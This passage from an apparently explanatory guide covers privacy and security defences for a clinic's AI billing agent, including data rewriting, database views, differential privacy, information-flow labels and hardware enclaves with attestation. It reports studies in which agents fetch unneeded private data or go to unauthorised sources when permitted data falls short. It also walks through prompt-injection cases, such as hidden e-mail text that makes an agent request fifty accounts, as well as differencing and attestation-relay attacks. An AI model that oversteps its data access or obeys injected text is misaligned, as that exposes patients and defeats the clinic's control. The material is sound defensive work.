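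The local model should have left out her age, which has no bearing on the answer. The twins are harder to leave out, because some billing rules allow a separate charge for each fetus. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, trained a rewriter to tell necessary details from unnecessary ones. In training, a rewrite scored −1 if any sensitive but unnecessary detail survived, and otherwise scored higher the more necessary details it kept. On medical exam questions with irrelevant personal details added, unnecessary details survived in 4.2% of its rewrites, compared with 46.7% for PAPILLON using Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy was 66.7% with its rewrites, 49.2% with PAPILLON's, and 60.7% when Llama answered alone. The hosted GPT-4o reached 79.5% when given the full question.

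Those leak rates count only details the researchers had listed in advance. When a language model judged the rewritten questions as a whole, it found combinations of details that could identify someone in 39.6% of the new rewriter's questions and 50.8% of PAPILLON's. The new rewriter also invented sensitive details in 6.6% of cases, including a pet Chihuahua in a question about a sick child. That invention doesn't harm privacy, but inventing a symptom could change the answer.

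Without her age, the patient is one of 12. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of local medical agents that consult remote specialist models, considers a patient at risk when ten or fewer patients match, a threshold taken from a US Medicare rule for publishing small numbers, so 12 would just pass. But the company hosting the model knows which customer sent the question, and if the clinic treats a quarter of the town's pregnant patients, the 12 possible patients become 3. A follow-up question about the date of the scan could reduce that to one. Buterin would therefore also hide the sender, using payment methods that don't reveal the account and networks that mix many people's traffic, neither of which comes with an ordinary business account. These would keep the company from linking one question to the next.

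Attacks on real medical text confirm that combinations of details can identify people. *DIRI* (2024) describes a system that correctly identified 9% of patients in a database of several thousand, using clinical notes in which existing tools had masked every identifier they found. It also cites the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney's finding that sex, birth date and postcode together single out 87% of people in the United States.

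A local model could estimate *k* before it sends a question and hold back anything too specific. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) added such an estimate to PAPILLON. After they tuned the system's instructions for answer quality and a higher *k*, leakage of explicit identifiers fell from 29% to 11% with one small local model but rose from 35% to 67% with another. The estimates also come from a language model's general knowledge of population statistics, which nobody has checked against real counts. The clinic could get a better estimate for its own patients by counting the matches in its database.

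### Disguising the task

A question with no personal details can still reveal what a clinic is trying to do. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health authority whose question about dividing scarce supplies among hospitals hints at an outbreak. In the paper's tests, a hosted model that saw requests without the sensitive values still identified the setting or the task on its first guess 93% to 99% of the time.

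Their system, PriCon, turns the problem into a different one with the same mathematical structure. It can present the hospital supplies as a question about the cheapest route through a computer network, and the local model translates the solution back. The hosted model's first guesses at what was disguised were never right, and the final solutions were all correct. Each task took about six or seven exchanges instead of one, and roughly four times as many tokens. But Wang and colleagues chose tasks that suit the method, and one of their three "local" models was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI doesn't release for local use. A clinic's own model might translate less reliably.

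The method also fails when the answer depends on facts about the real subject, such as the effects of a drug. The question about the twins is one example, because the clinic can't learn how to bill for a second fetus from a puzzle about network routes. The clinic would do better to keep the billing rules on its own machine, as Buterin does with his manuals, and let the local model look them up.

For the context, the choice comes down to this, assuming that the clinic also blocks unlisted addresses:

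| Where the model runs | Injected text | The model's own mistakes or misconduct | A careless or deceived user | The operator | Another customer on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model** | No | No | No | No | No: depends on the model service |
| **Local model that consults a hosted one** | Partly: replies and questions can still leak | Partly: same routes | Partly: same routes | Partly: hides names better than combinations of details | Partly: same limits |
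| **Local model only** | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses, not replies | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses, not replies | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses, not replies | Yes | Yes |

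## Restricted data stores

A restricted data store limits what the agent can read, so a hijacked agent can leak less data. This limit is useful even if the model runs locally, because an attacker can still e-mail the agent a request for data from fifty accounts.

Agents also read more data than they need when nobody is attacking them. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 routine tasks with invented records. In one task, the agent needed two of a patient's laboratory results. It could request only those two fields or type an asterisk to get the whole record, including her home address and national identity number. The agents fetched data they didn't need in 7% to 52% of cases, and those that completed more tasks generally fetched more. An instruction to respect privacy reduced the unnecessary fetching, but by less than half in every agent that received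 it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the owner of the workflow, not the agent, set the limits.

### Views and row-level rules

A view is a saved query that the database presents as if it were a table. The clinic can let the agent's database account read one view and nothing else:

```
CREATE VIEW billing AS
  SELECT charge_id, patient_id, visit_date, amount, paid
  FROM accounts;
GRANT SELECT ON billing TO billing_agent;
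```

The agent now can't read diagnoses or addresses, whatever query it writes, and it can't change anything. It can still list every patient's charges. To prevent that, the clinic adds a row-level rule, a condition that the database applies to every query.

1. A patient sends a question. The clinic's application works out who she is, preferably from her login on the clinic's website, since anyone can forge the sender's address on an e-mail.
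2. The application opens a database session and sets her patient number for that session.
3. Hidden text in the message leads the agent to request fifty accounts.
4. The database adds the condition "only this patient" and returns one account.

This is the first protection that fully blocks the fifty-account e-mail, but it's easy to set up badly. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, developers often keep the patient number in a session setting that any SQL command can change, so an agent that writes its own SQL could switch to another patient. The application should run the query and offer the agent a tool with no field for the patient number. Views can also remove the protection. By default, a PostgreSQL view reads a table with the rights of the view's owner, and a table's owner normally bypasses row-level rules, so a clinic that lets one account own both may get no row-level protection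 when it queries the view.

### Stand-in tokens

A data store can also use tokenisation, which replaces sensitive values with placeholders, much like PAAC's labels. For example, an agent can draft a letter to PATIENT_83, and a trusted program replaces the placeholder with the patient's name when the letter is sent.

The tokens should be random. If the clinic computed them from phone numbers with a public formula, an attacker could run the formula on every possible number and look for matches. The clinic also has to decide how long a token lasts. A permanent token lets the agent connect a patient's charges with her visits, but anyone who collects the agent's prompts can make the same connections and may recognise her from the combination. Using a new token for each session limits how much they can connect.

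The program that restores the real values needs rules about where it can send them, as a credential broker does. Otherwise, injected text could cause it to send a patient's real phone number to a stranger. Tokenisation works much better on database columns than on letters, where a patient may mention her name, her employer and her sister's illness in one sentence.

### Filtering by task

Unlike a view, which stays the same for every task, a filter can choose fields for each one. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version for personal assistants that answer questions from outsiders, such as a restaurant taking a booking. Before any contact with the outsider, a separate model reads the user's task and selects the fields the task needs, and the assistant receives only those fields.

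Without the filter, an outsider could get more of the user's data by inventing a story, such as an alien invasion that made the data necessary to save Earth. One such question reduced the share of private data that a Gemini Ultra assistant protected from 94% to 45%, whereas with the filter the assistant protected 97%.

The user profiles in that test were lists of named fields. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents with less structured data. The agents were given 246 tasks on copies of shopping, discussion and software sites, along with chats and e-mails that mixed useful facts with irrelevant private ones. They disclosed irrelevant private facts in roughly 10% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model. Having GPT-4o clean the text beforehand gave unsatisfactory results, probably because separating facts in a conversation is harder than choosing fields from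 a list. A privacy instruction with worked examples reduced the range to between 6% and 18%, but the agents completed slightly fewer tasks.

Newer agents still overshare. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on business workflows. They scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work, but they copied 51% of the private facts that should have stayed out of support tickets into them. For handoff notes, the figure was 35%. The clinic's agent might similarly mention a patient's symptoms in a note to the payment service.

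A filter can also check what the agent is about to send. *ArguShield*, a system that Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, describe, examines every value in a tool call before the call goes out. It checks where the value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this recipient should have it. It then sends the value, removes it or asks the user. On 60 everyday tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, four models averaged:

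| Protection | Private values released without permission | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 97% |
| Privacy instruction | 4% | 75% |
| ArguShield | 9% | 97% |

The instruction made the agents leak less but also withhold information they needed. ArguShield's completion rate is based on the user approving every request, and it falls to 93% if the user refuses them all. About one value in five triggers a request, so approval fatigue could return. On AgentDAM's tasks, the filter reduced unauthorised releases from 75% to 13%, while completion fell from 97% to 94%. Most of what still got through was minor. In the everyday tasks, ArguShield missed 55% of low-risk details, such as preferences, but only 2% of serious ones, such as medical and financial details.

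### Computed answers

An agent can do some jobs without seeing individual records. If the clinic's manager asks how much the clinic billed for scans in October, the data store can add up the charges and give the agent only the total.

Totals can still reveal a single patient's bill. Suppose ten patients had scans on Monday, and only one of them, Maria Lopez, lives on Elm Street. An attacker who controls the agent asks two questions:

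```
total for Monday's ten scan patients              $4,310
total for the nine who don't live on Elm Street   $3,460
difference: Maria Lopez's bill                      $850
```

This is a differencing attack. The store could refuse questions about fewer than ten people, but the attacker could add the same twenty patients to both groups and subtract as before. Checking each question against all earlier ones quickly becomes impractical, and the checks would miss anything the attacker has learned elsewhere.

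Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, solves this by adding random noise to each answer. Let *D* and *D′* be two databases that are identical except that one lacks a single person's records. A randomised method *M* of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers:

```
Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]
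```

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, adding or removing Maria's records from the database makes any given answer at most about 2.7 times as likely. An attacker who sees the answer can therefore conclude little about her, whatever else they know.

For a total, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the true answer. The clinic has to put a limit on Δ, so suppose it counts at most $1,000 per patient:

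```
noise scale = Δ / ε = $1,000 / 1 = $1,000
```

Each total is now wrong by $1,000 on average. When the attacker subtracts one from the other, the errors combine and the difference has a standard deviation of $2,000, so the attacker learns almost nothing about an $850 bill.

But the attacker can repeat the questions, and if the store draws new noise each time, the errors tend to cancel out. After 100 repetitions of both questions, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of only $200, which puts Maria's bill somewhere near $850. The definition accounts for this because the ε values of successive answers add up. These 200 answers have a combined ε of 200, which is too high to give a useful privacy guarantee.

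The store therefore needs a privacy budget, which is a limit on the total ε, and must stop answering when the budget runs out. Spreading a budget of 1 over 100 questions leaves 0.01 for each and raises the noise scale to $100,000. Agents make budgeting harder, since one agent can ask thousands of questions in an afternoon. All the clinic's agents should share one budget, and a new session must not reset it.

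The noise also makes answers about small groups too inaccurate to use. An average error of $1,000 is 23% of Monday's $4,310 total, but only about 0.02% of the $4.31 million total for 10,000 patients with the same average bill. The method suits the manager's annual report, but it can't be used to tell Maria what she owes, because it hides individual bills. To answer her, the billing agent needs the one-patient view.

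### Labels that follow the data

Once an agent has read a value, an ordinary harness doesn't track where the value came from or who may receive it. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent's model in two. A planner chooses the tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL adds labels that follow each value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design, which would handle a billing question like this:

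1. The planner receives only the clinic's instruction to answer the next message. It writes a program for the whole job.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan. It fetches the message and the account and stores them in variables whose contents the planner can't see.
3. The quarantined model reads both and writes an answer, which goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter labels each variable with its sources and permitted readers. The answer inherits the restrictions of everything that went into it.
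5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the clinic's rules. It mails the answer only if the recipient may read all of it.

The planner's program might look like this:

```
message = read_next_message()
account = look_up_account(message.patient)
answer  = quarantined_model("Answer the question", message, account)
send_mail(to=message.patient, body=answer)
```

Hidden instructions to fetch fifty accounts reach only the quarantined model, which has no way to fetch them. They could still make the model's answer wrong, so that the patient reads, for example, that she owes nothing.

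The labels also catch accidental disclosures. Maria's statement lists {Maria, clinic} as its permitted readers, and the statement of another patient, John, lists {John, clinic}. If the agent attaches John's statement to a reply to Maria, the interpreter blocks the message because Maria isn't on John's list. Text that draws on both statements may go only to the clinic, the one reader on both lists.

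*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planner decide one step at a time. FIDES hides a result in a variable only when the result's label is more restrictive than that of the planner's context. The planner may open the variable, but its context then takes on the result's label, and the rules forbid some later actions. The planner can often avoid this by having the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the message asks for a refund, since the answer is too short to contain an attacker's instructions.

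Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks with planted injections. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES. Without enforcement of the rules, 21 did. Security cost a good deal of usefulness, even when nobody attacked:

| Tasks completed | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
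| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Some of these losses are intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other losses came from GPT-4o's errors with variables, and switching to a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the travel score to 68%.

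CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). But when *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later tested it on teams of agents doing multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

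Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. In every remaining success, one agent had pasted outside text into its instructions to another, whose planner treated the text as a command. No attack succeeded when the researchers sent such text through a separate data channel. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either defense, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and a real attacker would adapt.

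Other successors try to recover some of the lost usefulness. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps, searches for a path that breaks a rule, and shows that path to the planner so the planner can repair the plan. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the quarantined model use tools when the labels permit it. This system and CaMeL both resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks.

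Labels tend to accumulate because a model's output inherits the label of everything the model read, including text that had no effect on the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that every value may end up with every label, which would make the labels useless. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the others. In its tests it kept the labels for almost all attacks, but because it missed some, it loses part of the guarantee that made labels attractive.

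Even with perfect labels, an agent's actions can reveal confidential data. A message to the cancer ward about a patient suggests a diagnosis even if it doesn't state one. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one person among a million. Labels also don't keep data from the company that hosts the quarantined model. The clinic could run that model locally and use a hosted planner that sees only instructions and variable names. To do this with FIDES, it would have to change the setup that Costa and colleagues tested, which hid untrusted values from the planner but not confidential ones.

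### When the agent can't know what it needs

An agent investigating a double charge might start with the account, then need the insurer's letter, and then the scanner's log. Nobody can list these records in advance, so a narrow view of the data may stop the agent halfway. How often this happens depends on the work. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent had to see some data before it could choose its next step. This was true of 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, and about 43% of banking and Slack tasks.

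Telling the agent to stay within limits doesn't solve the problem. In tests of six models, *GapLeak* (2026) found that agents went to unauthorised sources when the permitted data lacked something they needed. Manipulated websites could then get them to disclose what they had collected. Instructions to use as little data as possible only partly reduced the leaks, and the agents completed fewer tasks. The limits have to be in the store, where the agent can't ignore them, and the agent needs a legitimate way to ask for more:

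1. The store shows the agent which kinds of record exist, without their contents.
2. The agent requests a specific item, such as the insurer's letter about charge 1042.
3. An ordinary program checks that the letter belongs to the current patient's charge and releases it. It refuses requests for other patients' records.
4. Requests that the program can't decide go to a clerk, and the store limits how many records one session can obtain.

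Most requests would then need no human decision. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES that reduces the number of human decisions further. Its planner knows the rules and takes them into account, and it can ask a person to vouch for a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. With OpenAI's o4-mini on AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many human decisions as FIDES and completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES. Vouching is risky, however, because a clerk who vouches for an e-mail also approves any instructions hidden in it as white text on a white background.

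The objection is strongest for open-ended searches, such as finding every billing error from last year. For these, the agent can write a program that runs inside the store, as with the spreadsheet of 10,000 payments. The store should let the program output only a short list of charge numbers, because a hijacked agent could otherwise use it to print the accounts.

If the clinic keeps its database on its own machines and uses a hosted model, the protection for its records depends on what the store gives the agent:

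| What the store provides | Injected text | The model's own mistakes or misconduct | A careless or deceived user | The operator | Another customer on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Any record the agent requests** | Partly: blocks unlisted addresses, not replies | Partly: same limits | Partly: same limits | Partly: hides only what the agent doesn't read | Yes |
| **One patient's billing fields** | Mostly: exposes one patient's charges at most | Mostly: same limit | Mostly: same limit | Mostly: reveals those fields | Yes |
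| **Totals with noise** | Mostly: while the privacy budget lasts | Mostly: same limit | Mostly: same limit | Mostly: same limit | Yes |
| **Full records with labels** | Mostly: actions can still give hints | Mostly: same limit | Partly: rules may trust the user's instructions | Partly: hides only what the models don't read | Yes |

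## How an enclave protects data in use

A hosted model has to read whatever the clinic's data store releases to it. Encryption on disk and on the network doesn't hide a patient's account from the server's operator while the model is working on it. Writing for the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, Martinez argues in *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here’s where to start* that agents make this old gap more serious because they process sensitive data continuously and nobody checks each step.

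An enclave makes the gap much smaller. The server still decrypts the account, but only inside a protected area that the processor prevents the server's own administrators from accessing.

### Encrypted memory and access checks

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe how this works in a confidential VM, an enclave the size of a whole virtual machine. A patient's letter would pass through it like this:

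1. When the VM starts, the processor creates an encryption key for it. The key exists only while the VM runs, and the hypervisor can't read it.
2. The letter arrives over an encrypted connection that ends inside the VM, and the software there decrypts it.
3. When the processor moves the letter out to the memory chips, a circuit in the memory controller encrypts it. The same circuit decrypts it when the processor needs it again.
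4. If the hypervisor or the host's operating system tries to read that part of memory, the processor checks which VM owns it and refuses. Someone who taps the memory chips gets only encrypted data.
5. The processor also blocks or detects attempts by the host to alter the letter or to put an older copy in its place.

The hypervisor still assigns memory and processor time, and the operator can use it to switch the VM off at any time. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists this kind of disruption among the risks the technology doesn't cover.

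Disks and network cards can't read the private memory either, so the VM has to encrypt data before sending it to them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) notes that users of Intel's confidential VMs must set up disk encryption themselves. A clinic that forgot to do so would protect the letter in memory but leave a readable copy on the operator's disk.

### Programs, virtual machines and GPUs

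Enclaves differ mainly in how much they enclose. A larger enclave is easier to use, but it has a larger trusted computing base, which is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program. The operating system stays outside the enclave, so the clinic doesn't have to trust it. But the program has to leave the enclave whenever it makes a system call, which is a request to the operating system, such as to open a file. Each exit takes time. Developers often put a small substitute operating system inside the enclave to handle some of these calls. Chrapek and colleagues used one called Gramine and found that a program could slow considerably if it made a call that Gramine only partly supported. SGX also has limited protected memory and can't include a GPU, the type of processor that runs most large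 models. Forough and colleagues consider SGX best for small, sensitive components, and the clinic's credential broker might be one.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (VM). Existing software runs in it without changes, but the clinic has to trust the entire operating system and every program installed on it. If the harness, the model and the mail tool share one VM, a flaw in the mail tool could expose all three. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) also protects whole VMs, which Arm calls realms. Two realms that have verified each other can share memory, so two agents could use one copy of a model. AMD uses a separate key for each VM, which prevents this kind of sharing. Most uses of CCA for agents are still research prototypes.

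NVIDIA's H100 and later GPUs extend the enclave's protection to the chips that run the model. A confidential GPU works only with a confidential VM, and the two agree on encryption keys at the start. The VM encrypts the letter and places it in a buffer that both can access. The GPU copies it into a protected region of its own memory, decrypts it there and runs the model on the decrypted letter. A firewall blocks the host from that region and from most of the GPU's control registers.

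Outsiders have trouble checking all this because much of the system is proprietary. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's registers from the host's side, 99.78% of the readings were zero, but 1,042 were not, and NVIDIA publishes no full description of what those registers do. The researchers also found that the driver encrypted its commands to the GPU but left most of the commands' metadata readable. A hostile host could use that metadata to follow the GPU's activity, and possibly to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

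The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory and relies on access rules instead. To read the memory directly, an attacker would have to open the chip package and probe inside it, an attack that NVIDIA excludes from its guarantees. Chrapek and colleagues expected the next generation, Blackwell, to encrypt its memory, but *CloakLM* (2026) describes Blackwell's memory as unencrypted too. Blackwell does encrypt traffic between GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that this traffic is readable on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so a model spread over several Hopper chips is less protected.

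| Enclave | What it encloses | Software the clinic must trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Intel SGX** | Part of one program | The enclosed code, often with a small substitute operating system |
| **Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA** | A virtual machine | A full operating system and every program in the VM |
| **NVIDIA H100 and later** | A region of GPU memory, joined to a confidential VM | Everything in the VM, including NVIDIA's driver, and the GPU's firmware |

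With all of them, the clinic also has to trust the chip makers and the firmware that runs the processor's protections.

### Attestation

The clinic can't see the remote machine, so a dishonest operator could advertise an enclave but run an ordinary server, or run a genuine enclave with software that saves every prompt. Attestation lets the clinic check the hardware and software before it sends any data.

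It relies on a hash function, *H*, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. As the enclave starts, each component goes into a register *R* before it runs:

```
R_new = H(R_old || H(component))
```

The two bars mean that the values are joined end to end. For an enclave with three components, the register develops like this:

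```
R0 = 0
R1 = H(R0 || H(firmware))
R2 = H(R1 || H(operating system))
R3 = H(R2 || H(model server))
```

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. If the operator loads a model server that saves prompts, *R3* changes. Loading the correct server afterwards doesn't hide the change, because it produces a fourth value that still depends on the third. The final value therefore identifies every component and the order in which they loaded.

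The clinic then asks for a signed report:

1. The clinic's program chooses a fresh random number and sends it to the enclave.
2. The enclave creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves it.
3. The processor signs a report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The report contains the register, the firmware version, the random number and the enclave's public key. (The last two usually share one small field, so the enclave puts a hash of both there.)
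4. The clinic's program checks each item. If they are all correct, it uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection that only the enclave can read.

Each check prevents a different trick:

| Check | What the operator could do if the clinic skipped it |
|---|---|
| **Signature** | Invent a report on an ordinary server |
| **Firmware version** | Use a genuine chip with old firmware that has a known flaw |
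| **Random number** | Reuse an old report, for example from an enclave whose private key has since leaked |
| **Expected hash** | Run a genuine enclave with software that saves every prompt |
| **Enclave's public key** | Show a genuine enclave's report while another machine receives the data |

The last trick is easy to overlook because the website certificate and the attestation report are both valid. According to *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), they prove little if they belong to different machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes the resulting attack, in which the attacker connects to a genuine enclave, obtains its report and presents it to the customer as their own. If the report contains only the random number, the attacker can read both connections. If it also contains the server's certificate or public key, the attack fails unless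 the matching private key leaks.

The GPU needs its own attestation. According to Gu and colleagues, a program in the VM follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU back to NVIDIA. The GPU's driver supplies some of these and could have been tampered with, so the program uses its own copy of the last certificate. It checks with NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate has been revoked, then compares up to 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

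Someone has to supply the expected hash for the software in the VM. If the operator publishes a hash but keeps the code secret, a match shows only that the enclave runs whatever the operator chose. The clinic, or an auditor it trusts, would need to inspect the source code, build the software from it and compute the hash.

### Releasing a key

Attestation can also decide who gets a key. The clinic might store an encrypted copy of its patient database in the cloud and keep the key on its own premises. NVIDIA describes a suitable procedure, although its main example is a company that wants to run a secret model on someone else's servers:

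1. A program in the confidential VM asks the clinic's key server for the database key.
2. The program collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU and sends them to the key server.
3. The key server passes them to a verification service, which compares them with the expected values and may consult Intel or NVIDIA.
4. If everything matches, the program receives a token and uses it to request the key.
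5. The key server sends the key to the VM, which decrypts the database in protected memory.

An operator who copied the encrypted database would have no key, and one who changed the VM's software would fail the third step. The clinic should run the key server and the verification service itself or have a company other than the cloud operator run them, because otherwise the operator could approve its own request.

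### The Secure Minions protocol

With Minions, the hosted model's operator can still read the facts that the local model extracts. Biderman and colleagues built the Secure Minions chat protocol to remove this exposure. They assume that the cloud provider and the data centre's staff may be hostile, and they trust the user's own computer, NVIDIA and AMD. If the clinic used it to ask about a double charge, the exchange would run like this:

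1. The clinic's computer creates a new key pair for the conversation. It exchanges public keys with the enclave, and both sides derive the same secret.
2. Before sending any patient data, the computer requests attestation. The reports must show a genuine AMD processor and a genuine H100, both in confidential mode, and the VM's hash must match the published one.
3. The computer encrypts and signs the question and numbers each message, so nobody can resend an old one unnoticed.
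4. The confidential VM decrypts the question and passes it to the GPU through their encrypted channel. The model answers, and the VM encrypts and signs the answer before it leaves.

Each conversation uses new keys, so someone who later steals a long-term key still can't read earlier questions. The report in the second step has to include the enclave's key from the first step, or someone could relay a report from another machine.

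Attestation added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat, but encrypting the messages took only milliseconds. Biderman and colleagues also compared how many requests the GPU could handle per second with and without protection. Across batches of 1 to 128 simultaneous requests, the average overhead was 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.3% for one with 32 billion. A larger model spends more of its time computing, which the protection barely slows, and less exchanging data with the processor.

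The prototype doesn't yet provide the protection the protocol is designed to give. It ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where part of the VM's code was closed-source, so users still had to trust Microsoft. Nobody had audited the software, and the researchers warn against using it for real work.

### What protection costs on large models

Other measurements of confidential GPUs range from almost no slowdown to about 40%. Chrapek and colleagues found that an H100 lost 4% to 8% of its output. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger slowdown on a rented Google server. The same hardware produced 17.7% more text without protection when running a 7-billion-parameter model, and 21.1% more when running a 30-billion-parameter model. Protection increased the wait for the first word by 21.8% and 27.8%, respectively. The paper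 suggests reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains much of this spread. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, but they ran each test twice on the same machine and changed only the protection. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their performance, while standard software lost 30% to 40%.

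The calculations themselves ran at full speed. The delay came from communication. Each instruction from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. One popular program for serving models sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation:

```
185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds per step
```

A step took only 4.5 milliseconds without protection, so the fixed delay cut output by a third. Serving more requests together spreads that delay over more work, and bundling the instructions removes most of it. Bundling a whole step into one instruction reduced the slowdown in a test program from 141% to 4%. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) finds a similar cause on other NVIDIA chips. It traces nearly all of one slowdown to 1,138 copying operations between processor and GPU, and recovers up to 92% of the lost performance by changing the software.

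Encrypted traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, in tests with fairly long answers. An agent's typical step is less favourable, because it sends a long context and gets back a short tool call. With 256-token answers and a set-up that made the GPUs exchange a lot of data, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as the input grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. A 397-billion-parameter model, arranged so that its GPUs exchanged less, went the other way, from 11.1% to 1.9%. (Asad and Grunseid had switched off some normal optimisations for this comparison, which made the losses larger.)

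Even the higher losses would hardly affect the clinic, since a billing reply that normally takes six seconds would take less than ten at a 35% loss. The loss matters more to the model company, which has to buy extra GPUs to serve millions of customers.

If the clinic needs only a small model, it may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models inside processor enclaves, which reduced throughput by roughly 5% to 6% with SGX and 6% to 11% with TDX. For a 7-billion-parameter model with few simultaneous requests, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much as the processor to generate the same amount of text. The GPU was cheaper for longer inputs or heavier traffic. The processor also encrypts its memory, while the H100 doesn't encrypt its own.

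### Computing on encrypted data

Cryptography can protect data in use without a trusted chip. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result. In some schemes, multiplying two encrypted bills gives their encrypted sum, so a cloud company could total the clinic's bills without seeing any of them.

Secure multi-party computation divides the data between companies instead. The clinic could split an $85 charge into two random-looking numbers, such as 312 and −227, and send one to each of two companies. Each company adds up its numbers for all the patients, and only the clinic combines the two totals. Neither company learns a charge unless they share their numbers with each other.

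Both methods suit simple totals, but for every word, a language model performs billions of operations that suit them far less. Forough and colleagues report an overhead of roughly 100 to 10,000 times, so a six-second reply would take between ten minutes and almost 17 hours. Homomorphic encryption alone also doesn't show that the server did the right calculation. Its great advantage is that a flaw in Intel's or NVIDIA's hardware can't expose the data.

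### What attestation leaves open

Attestation proves which software started on which hardware. This is narrower than Martinez's claim that attestation "doesn't just claim security, it proves it." If the software has a flaw that lets one customer read another's prompts, the flawed version still produces the expected hash. So does a model server whose published code sends copies of prompts to its maker, which is why someone has to read the code.

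An enclave also doesn't protect against injected text. The enclave records its software before the e-mail with hidden white text arrives, and the e-mail doesn't change the register because it is data. The clinic could perform every check correctly and encrypt the e-mail, and the model would still receive the attacker's instructions. If the model then outputs a request for fifty accounts, the request that reaches the clinic's harness really does come from the enclave the clinic checked.

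The random number shows that the attestation report is recent, but Forough and colleagues warn that an operator may still be able to return a VM to an earlier saved state. If the clinic's agent kept its list of completed refunds in the VM, restoring yesterday's copy could lead it to pay the same refund twice, even though attestation would still show the right software. The clinic should therefore check refunds against the payment service's own records.

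The operator can also see when messages pass and how long they are. A burst of long exchanges after a visit from the clinic's cancer specialist might reveal something even though the operator can't read the text. The protection also depends on the hardware working as its makers describe, and researchers have shown that several generations of chips did not.

If the clinic runs the harness on its own machines and checks the attestation, moving the hosted model into an enclave changes the protection of the context in the last two columns:

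| Where the model runs | Injected text | The model's own mistakes or misconduct | A careless or deceived user | The operator | Another customer on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary hosted service** | No | No | No | No | No: depends on the model service |
| **Hosted service in an enclave** | No | No | No | Mostly: hides the text, but not its timing or length | Mostly: depends on the hardware and the enclave's software |

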